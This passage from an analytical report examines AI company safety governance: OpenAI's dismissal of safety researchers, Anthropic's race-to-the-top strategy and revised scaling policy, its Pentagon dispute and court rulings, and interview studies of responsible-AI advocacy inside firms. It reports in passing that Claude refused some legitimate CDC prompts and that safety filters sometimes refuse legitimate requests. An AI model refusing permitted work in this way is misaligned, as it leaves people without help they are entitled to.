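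Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

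Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email through access it had given her for recruiting, and that she had told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about less monitorable designs in OpenAI's newest models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

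OpenAI has not said publicly which policies they broke or what information they mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. It had dismissed people in similar circumstances before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that two researchers were fired in April 2024, one from a safety team and the other a former member of one. An AI company has secrets worth protecting, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to disclose them.

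The firings affect other staff regardless of who is right. The three wrote that internal rules on the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, a researcher answering an investigator's question could not be sure what she was allowed to say, and after the firings she has good reason to say less. That weakens the arrangement in which safety staff work inside research while outsiders check on the company, because the outsiders depend on those staff to tell them where to look.

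### What outsiders could check

Testing time is the easiest evidence to collect. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That is plausible for a standard set of questions, but less so for testers who have to invent new ways of making a model misbehave. Preparedness was clearly a team at the time, so the 2026 reorganization can't explain that cut. METR and other outside evaluators could publish how many days they had with the version OpenAI released. If testers get less time after July 2026 than before, and find problems they would have caught with earlier access, Chen's argument for the merger will be hard to defend.

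Launch delays are more informative but harder to count. OpenAI announced its September delay, but nobody outside the company knows how often safety staff asked for a delay and didn't get one. OpenAI could publish how often its Safety Advisory Group recommended holding back a model and what the company's leaders then decided. Even a short list would help, especially if it included delays over harms that weren't already in the news.

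Readers could use the published risk reports to check whether anyone is looking at the whole risk. If divided duties are a problem, the reports should have competent chapters on biological weapons and hacking but little on how a model's abilities combine, or on what happens when thousands of copies work together. Readers could also check whether each report comes out with the model and whether it covers the failures users later run into. OpenAI has skipped reports before. It released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying the model wasn't at the frontier.

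All of these comparisons are weakened because each new model is more capable than the last. OpenAI could have more incidents under a better structure, or need longer tests to stay as safe as before. Outsiders working inside the company could account for that, because they would see the warnings as well as the accidents. OpenAI has publicly committed to embedding independent safety auditors. The three researchers asked it to keep that commitment, and according to Bot Mutiny, an internal memo defending their dismissal supported keeping it.

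## Anthropic and safety as a company's selling point

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning in May 2024. Anthropic was an obvious choice because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had founded it in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers, and no large AI company has done more to present itself as the safe one. Anthropic sells its Claude language models mostly to businesses.

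In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach splits the founders' reasoning into two parts. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies build it, so careful companies should stay among the leaders. This is expensive, so Anthropic has to make a lot of money. The second is that if careful companies compete on safety, their rivals will have to follow, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", so Anthropic's success makes other companies safer. If both parts are right, business and safety hardly conflict.

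### The race to the top, step by step

In its commercial form, the argument goes like this:

1. One company makes safer models than its rivals, and customers choose them for that reason.
2. The rivals lose business and copy the safer company's practices.
3. Once enough of them have done so, the practices become standard across the industry, and lawmakers may then require them.

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it and care about it. A law firm can test whether a model invents court cases, but it would struggle to test whether the same model would help a stranger make a nerve agent. It also has little reason to pay for that answer, since the firm is unlikely to be the victim. Rivals will copy a safety practice only if going without it would hurt them more than adopting it. The industry's standard rises only if the least careful companies also adopt the practice and keep it when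 it becomes expensive.

Anthropic's own version of the argument doesn't depend on customers alone. In a post announcing a new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) defined the race as companies having incentives to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Regulators could also create those incentives, as could researchers through their choice of where to work. The argument could therefore hold even if customers didn't care about safety, though it would then have much less to do with selling it.

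### What customers pay for

Businesses buy Claude, but it is unclear how much they are paying for safety. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, is making Claude available to all of its more than 276,000 employees, according to Anthropic. An auditor has good reasons to want a reliable model, but Claude is also one of the most capable models on the market, and the contract alone isn't enough to tell which quality KPMG paid for. Better evidence would be a customer who accepted a weaker or more expensive model because it was safer, but public examples are hard to find.

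The US government is a more informative customer to study because it inspected what it bought. Defense officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to work on top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. So at least one customer could see a form of safety and insisted on it, though this was mainly security to protect the government's own secrets and systems.

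Safeguards that protect other people were less welcome. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has no filter that can block a request.

"Safety" therefore covers some work that improves the product and some limits that can lose a sale.

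| Safety work | What a paying customer gets | What it can cost Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training Claude to do what people intend | Fewer mistakes in the customer's own work | Research and computing |
| Security | Protection for the customer's data and systems | Staff time and long inspections |
| Filters against help with chemical and biological weapons | Little, and sometimes a refusal of a legitimate request | Running costs and annoyed customers |
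| Bans on particular uses | Nothing, if the customer wants that use | The sale |
| A promise to pause development | Nothing, and perhaps a long wait for the next model | Its place among the leaders |

Any AI company has commercial reasons to make its models reliable and secure, and its rivals will copy whatever works. So the race to the top makes a difference only if it also spreads filters, bans and promises to pause, which few customers ask for.

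The evidence is clearer that Anthropic's reputation attracts staff. Leike is one example, as are the colleagues Joshua Saxe admired at Meta. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company may be able to justify some unprofitable caution if it helps with hiring.

### Whether rivals copied the safety policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then promises. If a model gained a certain ability, such as helping someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In May 2025 it began applying ASL-3, which includes filters on what users type and what Claude answers. The most demanding promise, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next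 level.

Rivals did follow Anthropic. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block help with bioweapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then began requiring companies to publish such frameworks, and GovAI agrees with Anthropic that the voluntary ones served as a foundation for these laws. Amodei said in a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had "often caused the other companies to follow us", and that it sometimes followed them (transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

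It is less clear that commercial competition caused the copying. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Google lost customers because they lacked a framework. Governments were also pressing for such policies, at AI safety summits in Britain in November 2023 and South Korea in May 2024. Anthropic may have mattered mostly because it had already written a policy that others could adapt.

The copying was also fairly cheap. Anthropic says it could apply ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", and publishing a framework costs far less than halting a model. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival, which means the least careful company can lead companies with such a rule to lower their standards.

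### The promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0. The 2025 version opened by repeating the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 instead has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is more ambitious, and Anthropic doesn't promise to carry it out alone.

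In return, Anthropic promised to be more open. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grade its own progress. One goal is to test its own systems with automated attacks that find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program do. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts will review the report with little or nothing blacked out.

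Anthropic attributed the change partly to the state of the science. It had expected tests to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. But its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low. Those tests aren't enough to prove that the risk is high either, and laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in these cases anyway, but it couldn't use uncertain results to persuade anyone else to act.

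Anthropic's other reasons concerned the difficulty of acting alone. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would be helping by the time models became this capable, but the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND describes the highest standard of protection against model theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

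Critics say Anthropic gave up the promise because it had become a competitive handicap. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, came close to agreeing when he told TIME that making commitments alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. TIME also reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Several companies are usually close to the front, so Anthropic could often conclude that it wasn't leading. Dubach thinks the first half of the founders' thesis is doing fine but the second is in trouble.

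The two sides agree that competition played a part, but disagree about whether a pause by one company would help. If Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, it would lose money and influence, and the danger might arrive at about the same time. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023. A promise to pause is valuable because it still applies when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels where pausing would have hurt it most. The scientific uncertainty is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a weaker reason to drop the pause.

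The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between February 24 and July 8, compared with three revisions in the policy's first 29 months. Some of these changes may be improvements, but it is hard for outsiders to rely on a document that changes almost monthly.

Shortly before Anthropic released version 3.0, safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic and warned of risks (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*, Scripps News). The best known of those leaving Anthropic was Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team researching safeguards. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't name a decision he objected to, so the letter isn't evidence that he left because of the coming revision. Still, departures like his are especially damaging to a company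 that recruits people by promising to take safety seriously.

### The Pentagon objects

On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, to discuss limits the company wouldn't drop, though no public evidence connects the two events.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

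Amodei argued partly from product quality, telling officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Ethics staff make the same kind of argument to engineers when they offer to help build a better product. At the meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them.

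This is a serious problem for the race to the top. In theory, rivals lose business because they lack Anthropic's limits, but here they stood to gain it. Anthropic formally refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's only protections were "safety theater". Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in April.

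On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth.

The dispute also won Anthropic some support. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, and the press reported at the time that Claude was rising to the top of Apple's chart of free apps as some people left ChatGPT in protest. Those downloads are some of the best evidence that ordinary users reward a company for its principles, but a free download is worth little compared with a government contract.

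The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) said that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told the Pentagon to call in real time whenever it needed an exception. Commanders would reasonably not want to depend on such calls, which is a good reason to buy from another supplier. But the government had also tried to stop other companies from buying from Anthropic.

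### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Federal District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic lost access to a model after delivering it. Lin also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later sought access to Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work, so the government evidently wanted Anthropic's capabilities even as it rejected the limits.

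On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had focused on how unpredictable AI models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

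Both rulings can stand because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government stressed this in September. Lin struck down the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic and one of the designations. The appeals court upheld the other designation, which lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' work on them.

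The government's main worry was that Anthropic could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into Claude before delivery. That should concern any company that sells safety. Anthropic offers other customers a model it has carefully trained to behave well, and the Pentagon saw the same skill in training as a means of sabotage. Every AI company shapes its models' behavior, but Anthropic had been unusually public about its values.

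A company can hardly sell safety without talking about it in public, and the publicity also hurt Anthropic. Michael wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the company had used the talks for its "own public relations", and Lin concluded that Anthropic's contract terms alone would not have led to the punishment.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision lets the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had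 reversed similar victories for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

A single hostile administration is only part of the market, and a hospital or a European ministry might value limits that the Pentagon rejected. But the dispute gave other AI companies a good reason not to copy Anthropic's bans, even if they admire them.

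### Why companies can't simply agree to be safer

In the race to the top, companies copy their rivals' safety practices because doing so is good for business. When a practice isn't good for business, companies could still agree to adopt it together, so that none of them is at a disadvantage. But antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer their customers less.

Amodei ran into this problem after he published an essay on September 12, 2026, urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026),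 they argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money.

The suit may well fail. Leaders who endorse an essay in public haven't necessarily made a deal, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer also argued that for-profit companies shouldn't control AI safety through private agreements. That worry is fair, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from smaller competitors.

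Amodei had seen the legal risk and asked in his essay for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Some kinds of cooperation are easier to defend than others. Two companies that share a method for catching dangerous requests can both improve their products, while two that agree to delay their next models deprive customers of something they are paying for. The market is therefore least likely to produce, on its own, the kind of cooperation that is most likely to attract a lawsuit.

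If every rival adopted Anthropic's safeguards, even without an agreement, the industry would be safer, but customers would no longer have safety as a reason to choose Claude over its competitors. Anthropic has published its policies anyway, giving up some of that advantage.

A law could impose the same costs on every company without the companies having to agree. But that September, Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The state laws that Anthropic counts among its successes mostly require companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and they let the companies decide much of what goes into those plans.

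## How ethics staff argue for their work inside companies

Anthropic makes its case for safety to customers, governments and the public. Most responsible AI staff have a much smaller audience, often a single product manager with a launch date, and they have to persuade that manager because they usually can't give orders.

Several groups of researchers have asked ethics staff how they argue for their work. Metcalf et al. and Ali et al. asked mainly about the obstacles, as did Bogdana Rakova, Rumman Chowdhury (before she joined Twitter) and others in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had led companies to spend more on this work. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, asked people at large technology companies what they say when colleagues resist.

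| Study | Interviews | When | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, plus fieldwork | Published in 2019 | Mostly team leaders at companies with over 1,000 employees |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, at 19 organizations | Late 2019 | Staff in product, policy, law, engineering and other jobs, 11 of whom did RAI work outside their official roles |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, plus about 40 hours at talks and webinars | Published in 2023 | Mostly current and former ethics workers |
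| Wang and colleagues | 16, at 13 companies | July to September 2023 | Ten scientists or engineers, four managers or executives, two product staff |
| Duran and colleagues | 22, of which 16 at one company | Published in 2025 | Self-described advocates, eight of whom had RAI in their job descriptions |

Interviews like these are better evidence of which arguments staff use than of which ones work. Staff describe how their own pitches went, and the researchers rarely asked the people who heard them. Controlled experiments would help, but Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 studies they reviewed. The samples also rely on personal contacts. Passi and Vorvoreanu both list Microsoft as their affiliation, and 16 of their 22 interviewees worked at the same company as they did. This probably made the conversations franker, but it makes the findings less informative about other employers.

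### The beliefs they run into

Metcalf and colleagues described three beliefs that ethics staff encounter throughout Silicon Valley. Meritocracy is the belief that successful people succeed because of their ability, and that the same ability will help them solve any other problem. Engineers who hold this belief trust themselves to judge whether a harm is realistic, and they easily dismiss a legislator who gets a technical detail wrong. Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical fixes, so unfairness can be fixed permanently, like a software bug. Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market rewards the best products and limits what a company can do. One executive complained that a company following rules that "kind of don't even exist" puts itself at a disadvantage.

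Ethics staff seldom challenge their colleagues' beliefs directly and instead present their work in ways that fit those beliefs. They offer engineers checklists or code that measures bias, because engineers know how to use them. They run training that treats the engineer as the person best placed to make the right decision. They make a business case to colleagues who think in terms of markets.

Some evidence suggests that ethics staff need to translate their arguments into terms their colleagues already use. For *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), researchers interviewed AI practitioners about AI agents, expecting them to reason from values such as fairness. Most rarely did, and many answered from the law, company policy or ordinary business practice. Someone who opens a meeting with an appeal to fairness may be relying on reasoning that few of the people present use to make decisions.

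### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

Ali and colleagues found three barriers that hold up ethics work even when everyone is friendly to it, as most product teams were.

Launch schedules are one obstacle for ethics staff. Product managers control the time and money that a fairness test needs, and their leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often called in the ethics staff only after training the model, when any serious change had to be rushed. Reviews at the design stage went much better. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if an ethical problem threatened to delay a launch.

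Many companies judge employees by how much they improve a few "North Star" numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. Making a model fairer rarely improves these numbers, and some product teams assumed it would make the model less accurate, though Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said this didn't happen in practice. Engineers who tried a fairness tool asked what score they had to reach, 80 percent or 85, and the ethics staff often had no answer. Supplying a number is risky too, because reviewers can take it as permission to stop once they reach it. Jen Gennai gave her reviewers at Google such a number when she suggested that 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough.

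James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on user engagement. His team studied whether to add friction to its products, which would make them safer but less absorbing. To persuade managers, the team needed strong evidence that the company would lose more money without the change than with it. James never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

To justify a change that slows a product down, an ethics team has to show that the expected savings from avoiding a scandal or lawsuit exceed the lost revenue. If the change costs $10 million a year in revenue and a scandal would cost $200 million, the change must cut the yearly chance of a scandal by more than 5 percentage points. The company can measure the lost revenue within weeks by trying the change on a sample of users, but nobody can measure the drop in the chance of a scandal that way. If the evidence is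 inconclusive, the product stays as it is, so uncertainty always counts against the ethics team.

The last barrier is the constant reorganization of teams. James had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff without formal power depend on knowing people. Dave, for example, used to find out who on a product team had the most influence and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. A reorganization makes this knowledge out of date. Frequent reorganizations may also help explain why so few people know that ethics teams exist. Ali and her colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of one at their employer, and only one of the six who replied had.

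A business case helps with the first two barriers. It gives the product manager something in return for the delay, and it measures ethics work in terms her bosses already use. It does little about reorganizations, because the next boss hasn't heard the argument and may care about different numbers.

### Fear of headlines

Wang and colleagues identified six groups of factors that influence companies: outside signals (the press, public opinion and customers), regulation, the company's structure and finances, arguments that tie responsible AI to the company's success, the company's culture and the individuals in it, and how easy the work is to do.

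All 16 of their interviewees mentioned the fear of bad press. Six kept examples of other companies' public failures ready for meetings, and one called this "the most effective thing". Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees raised possible failures instead, asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about" some feature. (ProPublica is an investigative news organization.) Another interviewee in that study took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and shared them with influential colleagues.

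Praise had much less effect. Wang and her colleagues heard only one notable example, of an organization that won a public ethics award and then felt it had to live up to it. This fits poorly with Anthropic's idea of a race to the top, since most of these companies seem to have wanted only to stay out of the news. But few of the interviewees worked for companies that sell AI models, and a bank or an electronics maker has less to gain from being known for safe AI than Anthropic does.

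Fear can also have the opposite effect. One interviewee's company did responsible AI work but kept it out of public view for fear that someone would criticize the attempt. Another interviewee said that press coverage invites lawsuits, and that even a weak lawsuit can expose embarrassing documents. A company that thinks this way may decide it is safer not to measure a harm.

Fear draws companies' attention to harms that have already been in the news. Metcalf and colleagues pointed out that companies study each other's scandals but rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch. They compared the companies to blinkered ponies that all have the same blind spots.

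Famous scandals may also be less persuasive now, at least to engineers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang et al., 2025) draws on about 22 hours of observing meetings and working sessions in 2023 at a company that was trying to introduce responsible AI. The company's governance team had written templates and training, which the data scientists mostly ignored. One skipped the section on fairness. Another team filled in the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The data scientists had all seen headlines about biased hiring software but didn't think these had anything to do with their own models. Executives may react differently to a scandal at a competitor, since they are responsible for their own company's reputation.

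Nahar and her colleagues then built an AI system that writes surprising stories about how the reader's own kind of product could cause harm. In one, software that schedules elevator repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the elevator traps the disabled employee who depends on it. They tested the stories with 29 practitioners, most of whom weren't already advocates. Those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found about five times as many new categories of harm.

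This is better evidence than an advocate's memory of a good meeting, but the study measured only what readers thought, and nobody knows whether they went on to change a product. It also can't separate moral from commercial concern. The elevator story ends with the company paying millions in fines and settlements, so readers might have been moved by concern for the man in the elevator or by the money the company lost.

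### Leaving out the word "ethics"

Kate, who promised engineers a better product, left out "fairness" and "ethics" because she thought they were loaded words. She also adopted each team's jargon. By the time Duran and colleagues did their interviews, "responsible AI" (RAI) had become a loaded term too. One advocate avoided saying "RAI" to her product team and talked about good design for users instead. Another dropped the term whenever it started an argument, and asked the team to imagine that three specific things had gone wrong a year later.

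Duran and her colleagues grouped the resistance that responsible AI advocates met into five problems. Coworkers hadn't heard of responsible AI, didn't see how it related to their product, saw its advocates as opponents, couldn't tell which risks their product had, or didn't know what to do about them. The advocates had 14 strategies for these problems, most of which involved making the request look small and familiar.

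One responsible AI advocate reminded a team that it had chosen not to run AI on confidential emails, and said this was already responsible AI. Another opened with "I'm not here to block you." To reach an executive who cared about customer feedback, an advocate would have the person who normally brought that feedback present the problem. One showed executives a table that rated the company "crawl", "walk" or "run" on about 50 practices, and every rating was "crawl". The executives were shocked and wanted to reach "walk", and the advocate could then tell them how many people that would take.

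Company policy helped advocates a great deal where it existed. At one company, a review committee could stop a product that didn't meet a minimum standard, so advocates no longer had to win every argument on its merits. They still preferred to keep the rule in reserve, and one compared it to a hammer that you first use to tap the nail.

### Standing out from rivals

Seven of the 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed said that news of other companies cutting or mistreating their responsible AI teams gave their own employer a reason to be different. Triveni Gandhi of Dataiku said something similar about her clients after the cuts at Twitter. The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 may therefore have given ethics staff at other companies a better argument for their work.

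Wang and her colleagues also claim that generative AI strengthens this argument. Training the largest models takes more computing power than most companies can afford, and a company that can't compete on its models could compete on how responsibly it uses them. The claim is plausible but rests mainly on one interviewee, who worked for an electronics company with more than 50,000 employees. Others said that generative AI had made people more aware of the risks, but that the pressure to launch had grown even more. Two of the three authors worked for a company in the responsible AI business, which would benefit if the claim were true. And Anthropic sells safety even though it also spends heavily on computing.

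Even if companies do compete on safety, they may not have to do much. One interviewee said everyone was trying to demonstrate responsibility for advanced AI, but "no one agrees on what's enough", so nobody can say a company has fallen short.

### What the speaker gets and gives up

Ethics staff who make a business case get a hearing from people who would otherwise be too busy. The business case also lets a manager agree without admitting she was about to do something wrong, and gives her an argument she can repeat to her own boss. An advocate told Duran and colleagues that sympathetic leaders can't pass a message up unless they have "something to hold on to", such as a single page or a few slides.

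When ethics staff argue that their work serves the company's interest, they accept that interest as the test of whether the work should be done. Wang and colleagues describe an advocate dealing with a team that wanted to collect as much data as possible. The advocate argued that better explanations of the system would lead people to talk to it more, which would give the team more data. A clearer system may well have been better for users, but the argument made it hard for the advocate to then question whether the team should collect so much.

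| Argument | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It will be a better product | The engineers' help, with no accusation | The option of not building the product |
| Look what happened to that other company | A manager's attention before the launch | Harms that have never made the news |
| Fixing it later will cost more | A reason to start early | Harms that the company would never have to fix |
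| It will set us apart from our rivals | Interest from sales and marketing | A say in how much is enough |
| Company policy requires it | Sometimes the power to stop a launch | Harms that the policy leaves out |

Not building a product is an important option. Several people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described cases in which the right answer was not to use AI. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, several groups said that someone should ask whether to use AI at all before anyone discusses how to make a system fair, and that the answer should be final. Someone who has promised to help with the launch is poorly placed to ask that question.

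Metcalf and colleagues argued that ethics staff who work entirely within the industry's beliefs end up confirming them, and that a finished checklist can give "the illusion of completion". Their interviewees knew their methods had flaws but thought them better than nothing. An advocate in the study by Wang and her colleagues made a similar defense, saying that you will never get the radical change you want, but what you do get is still better than what would happen otherwise.

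I think both sides are right about different harms.

Ethics staff lose nothing by arguing from profit when a harm drives away customers, since the moral and commercial arguments support the same action. But the business case is weak if the harm falls on people the company doesn't need, like the artists in the Microsoft memo, and staff who have argued only from profit then have no other argument to fall back on.

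One person Wang and colleagues interviewed found that appealing to coworkers' morals often worked. An advocate can use a moral argument with an engineer and a commercial one with the person who approves the budget.

The state of the economy may matter more than how well anyone argues. Five of the 16 said there was more money for this work when markets were good, and three said the recent downturn and hiring freezes had made the work harder. This fits the no-difference claim, although a good argument could still determine which team gets the remaining money.

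### Who pays when the argument fails

A product manager who ignores a warning usually still gets credit for the launch. The person who gave the warning may have lost goodwill, annoyed a manager and missed work that counts toward promotion. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work himself. He realized that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he would be the one to find it and would effectively have to become a whistleblower without protection.

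Volunteers are especially vulnerable. Some in the study by Rakova and colleagues couldn't work out how to fit their responsible AI work into their performance reviews. Yet in several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release. A few interviewees described stress, and some had left their employers within about a year. Employees with official responsible AI jobs face a different problem, because a company often has only one such team. An engineer with a bad manager can move to another team, but members of the responsible AI team have to put up with the manager or quit.

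The risk is also greater for people from marginalized groups, who do much of this work. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said some of the pushback reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, and that she had to answer it gracefully. Many of the people Ali and her colleagues interviewed mentioned what had happened to Timnit Gebru at Google.

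Business language doesn't reliably protect the speaker. An advocate who grew up in East Africa told Duran and colleagues about presenting a responsible AI goal to an executive early in their career. The advocate had worked with several managers to prepare a carefully worded commercial argument that the company should care about the issue because its customers did. The executive took it as a claim that the company's technology was racist and kept returning to race.

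A business case can also create a risk, because it is a prediction. If an advocate warns that a feature will cause a scandal and none follows, managers will remember a false alarm, even if the feature hurt people who never made the news. One person told Wang and colleagues that executives may resist responsible AI if earlier efforts didn't benefit the company.

Many advocates protect themselves by choosing whom they work with. One advocate whom Duran and her colleagues interviewed found it so draining to work with people who didn't care that they now spent most of their limited time on people who did. Some ethics workers in the study by Ali and her colleagues also gave up on indifferent teams. This is a sensible way to avoid burnout, but it means the teams most likely to overlook a harm get the least help.

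Formal reviews take some of the pressure off individual employees, because objections come up as part of the process. Only a small minority of the people Ali and her colleagues spoke to described such a process at their companies. Duran and her colleagues found that companies with a formal process still needed advocates, because teams had to work out how to meet a policy's standard in a particular product.

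## Which work gets done when ethics must serve the business

A business case can persuade a product manager to listen, but it also affects which changes she agrees to. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer asked ethics staff which of their projects ended up changing a product.

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and her colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell technology to other businesses. Most were engineers or product managers. The researchers didn't recruit lawyers or policy staff, because they wanted people who worked directly on products. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and some after their interviews.

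The study's title adapts the software term "minimum viable product", which means the most basic version of a product worth releasing. Minimum viable ethics is the ethics work that gets done because it also helps the company comply with the law, improves the product for users or helps the company out of a crisis. Other ethics work usually waits. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness said that if a problem posed no near-term legal risk, and fixing it would clearly hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

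### Law, quality and crisis

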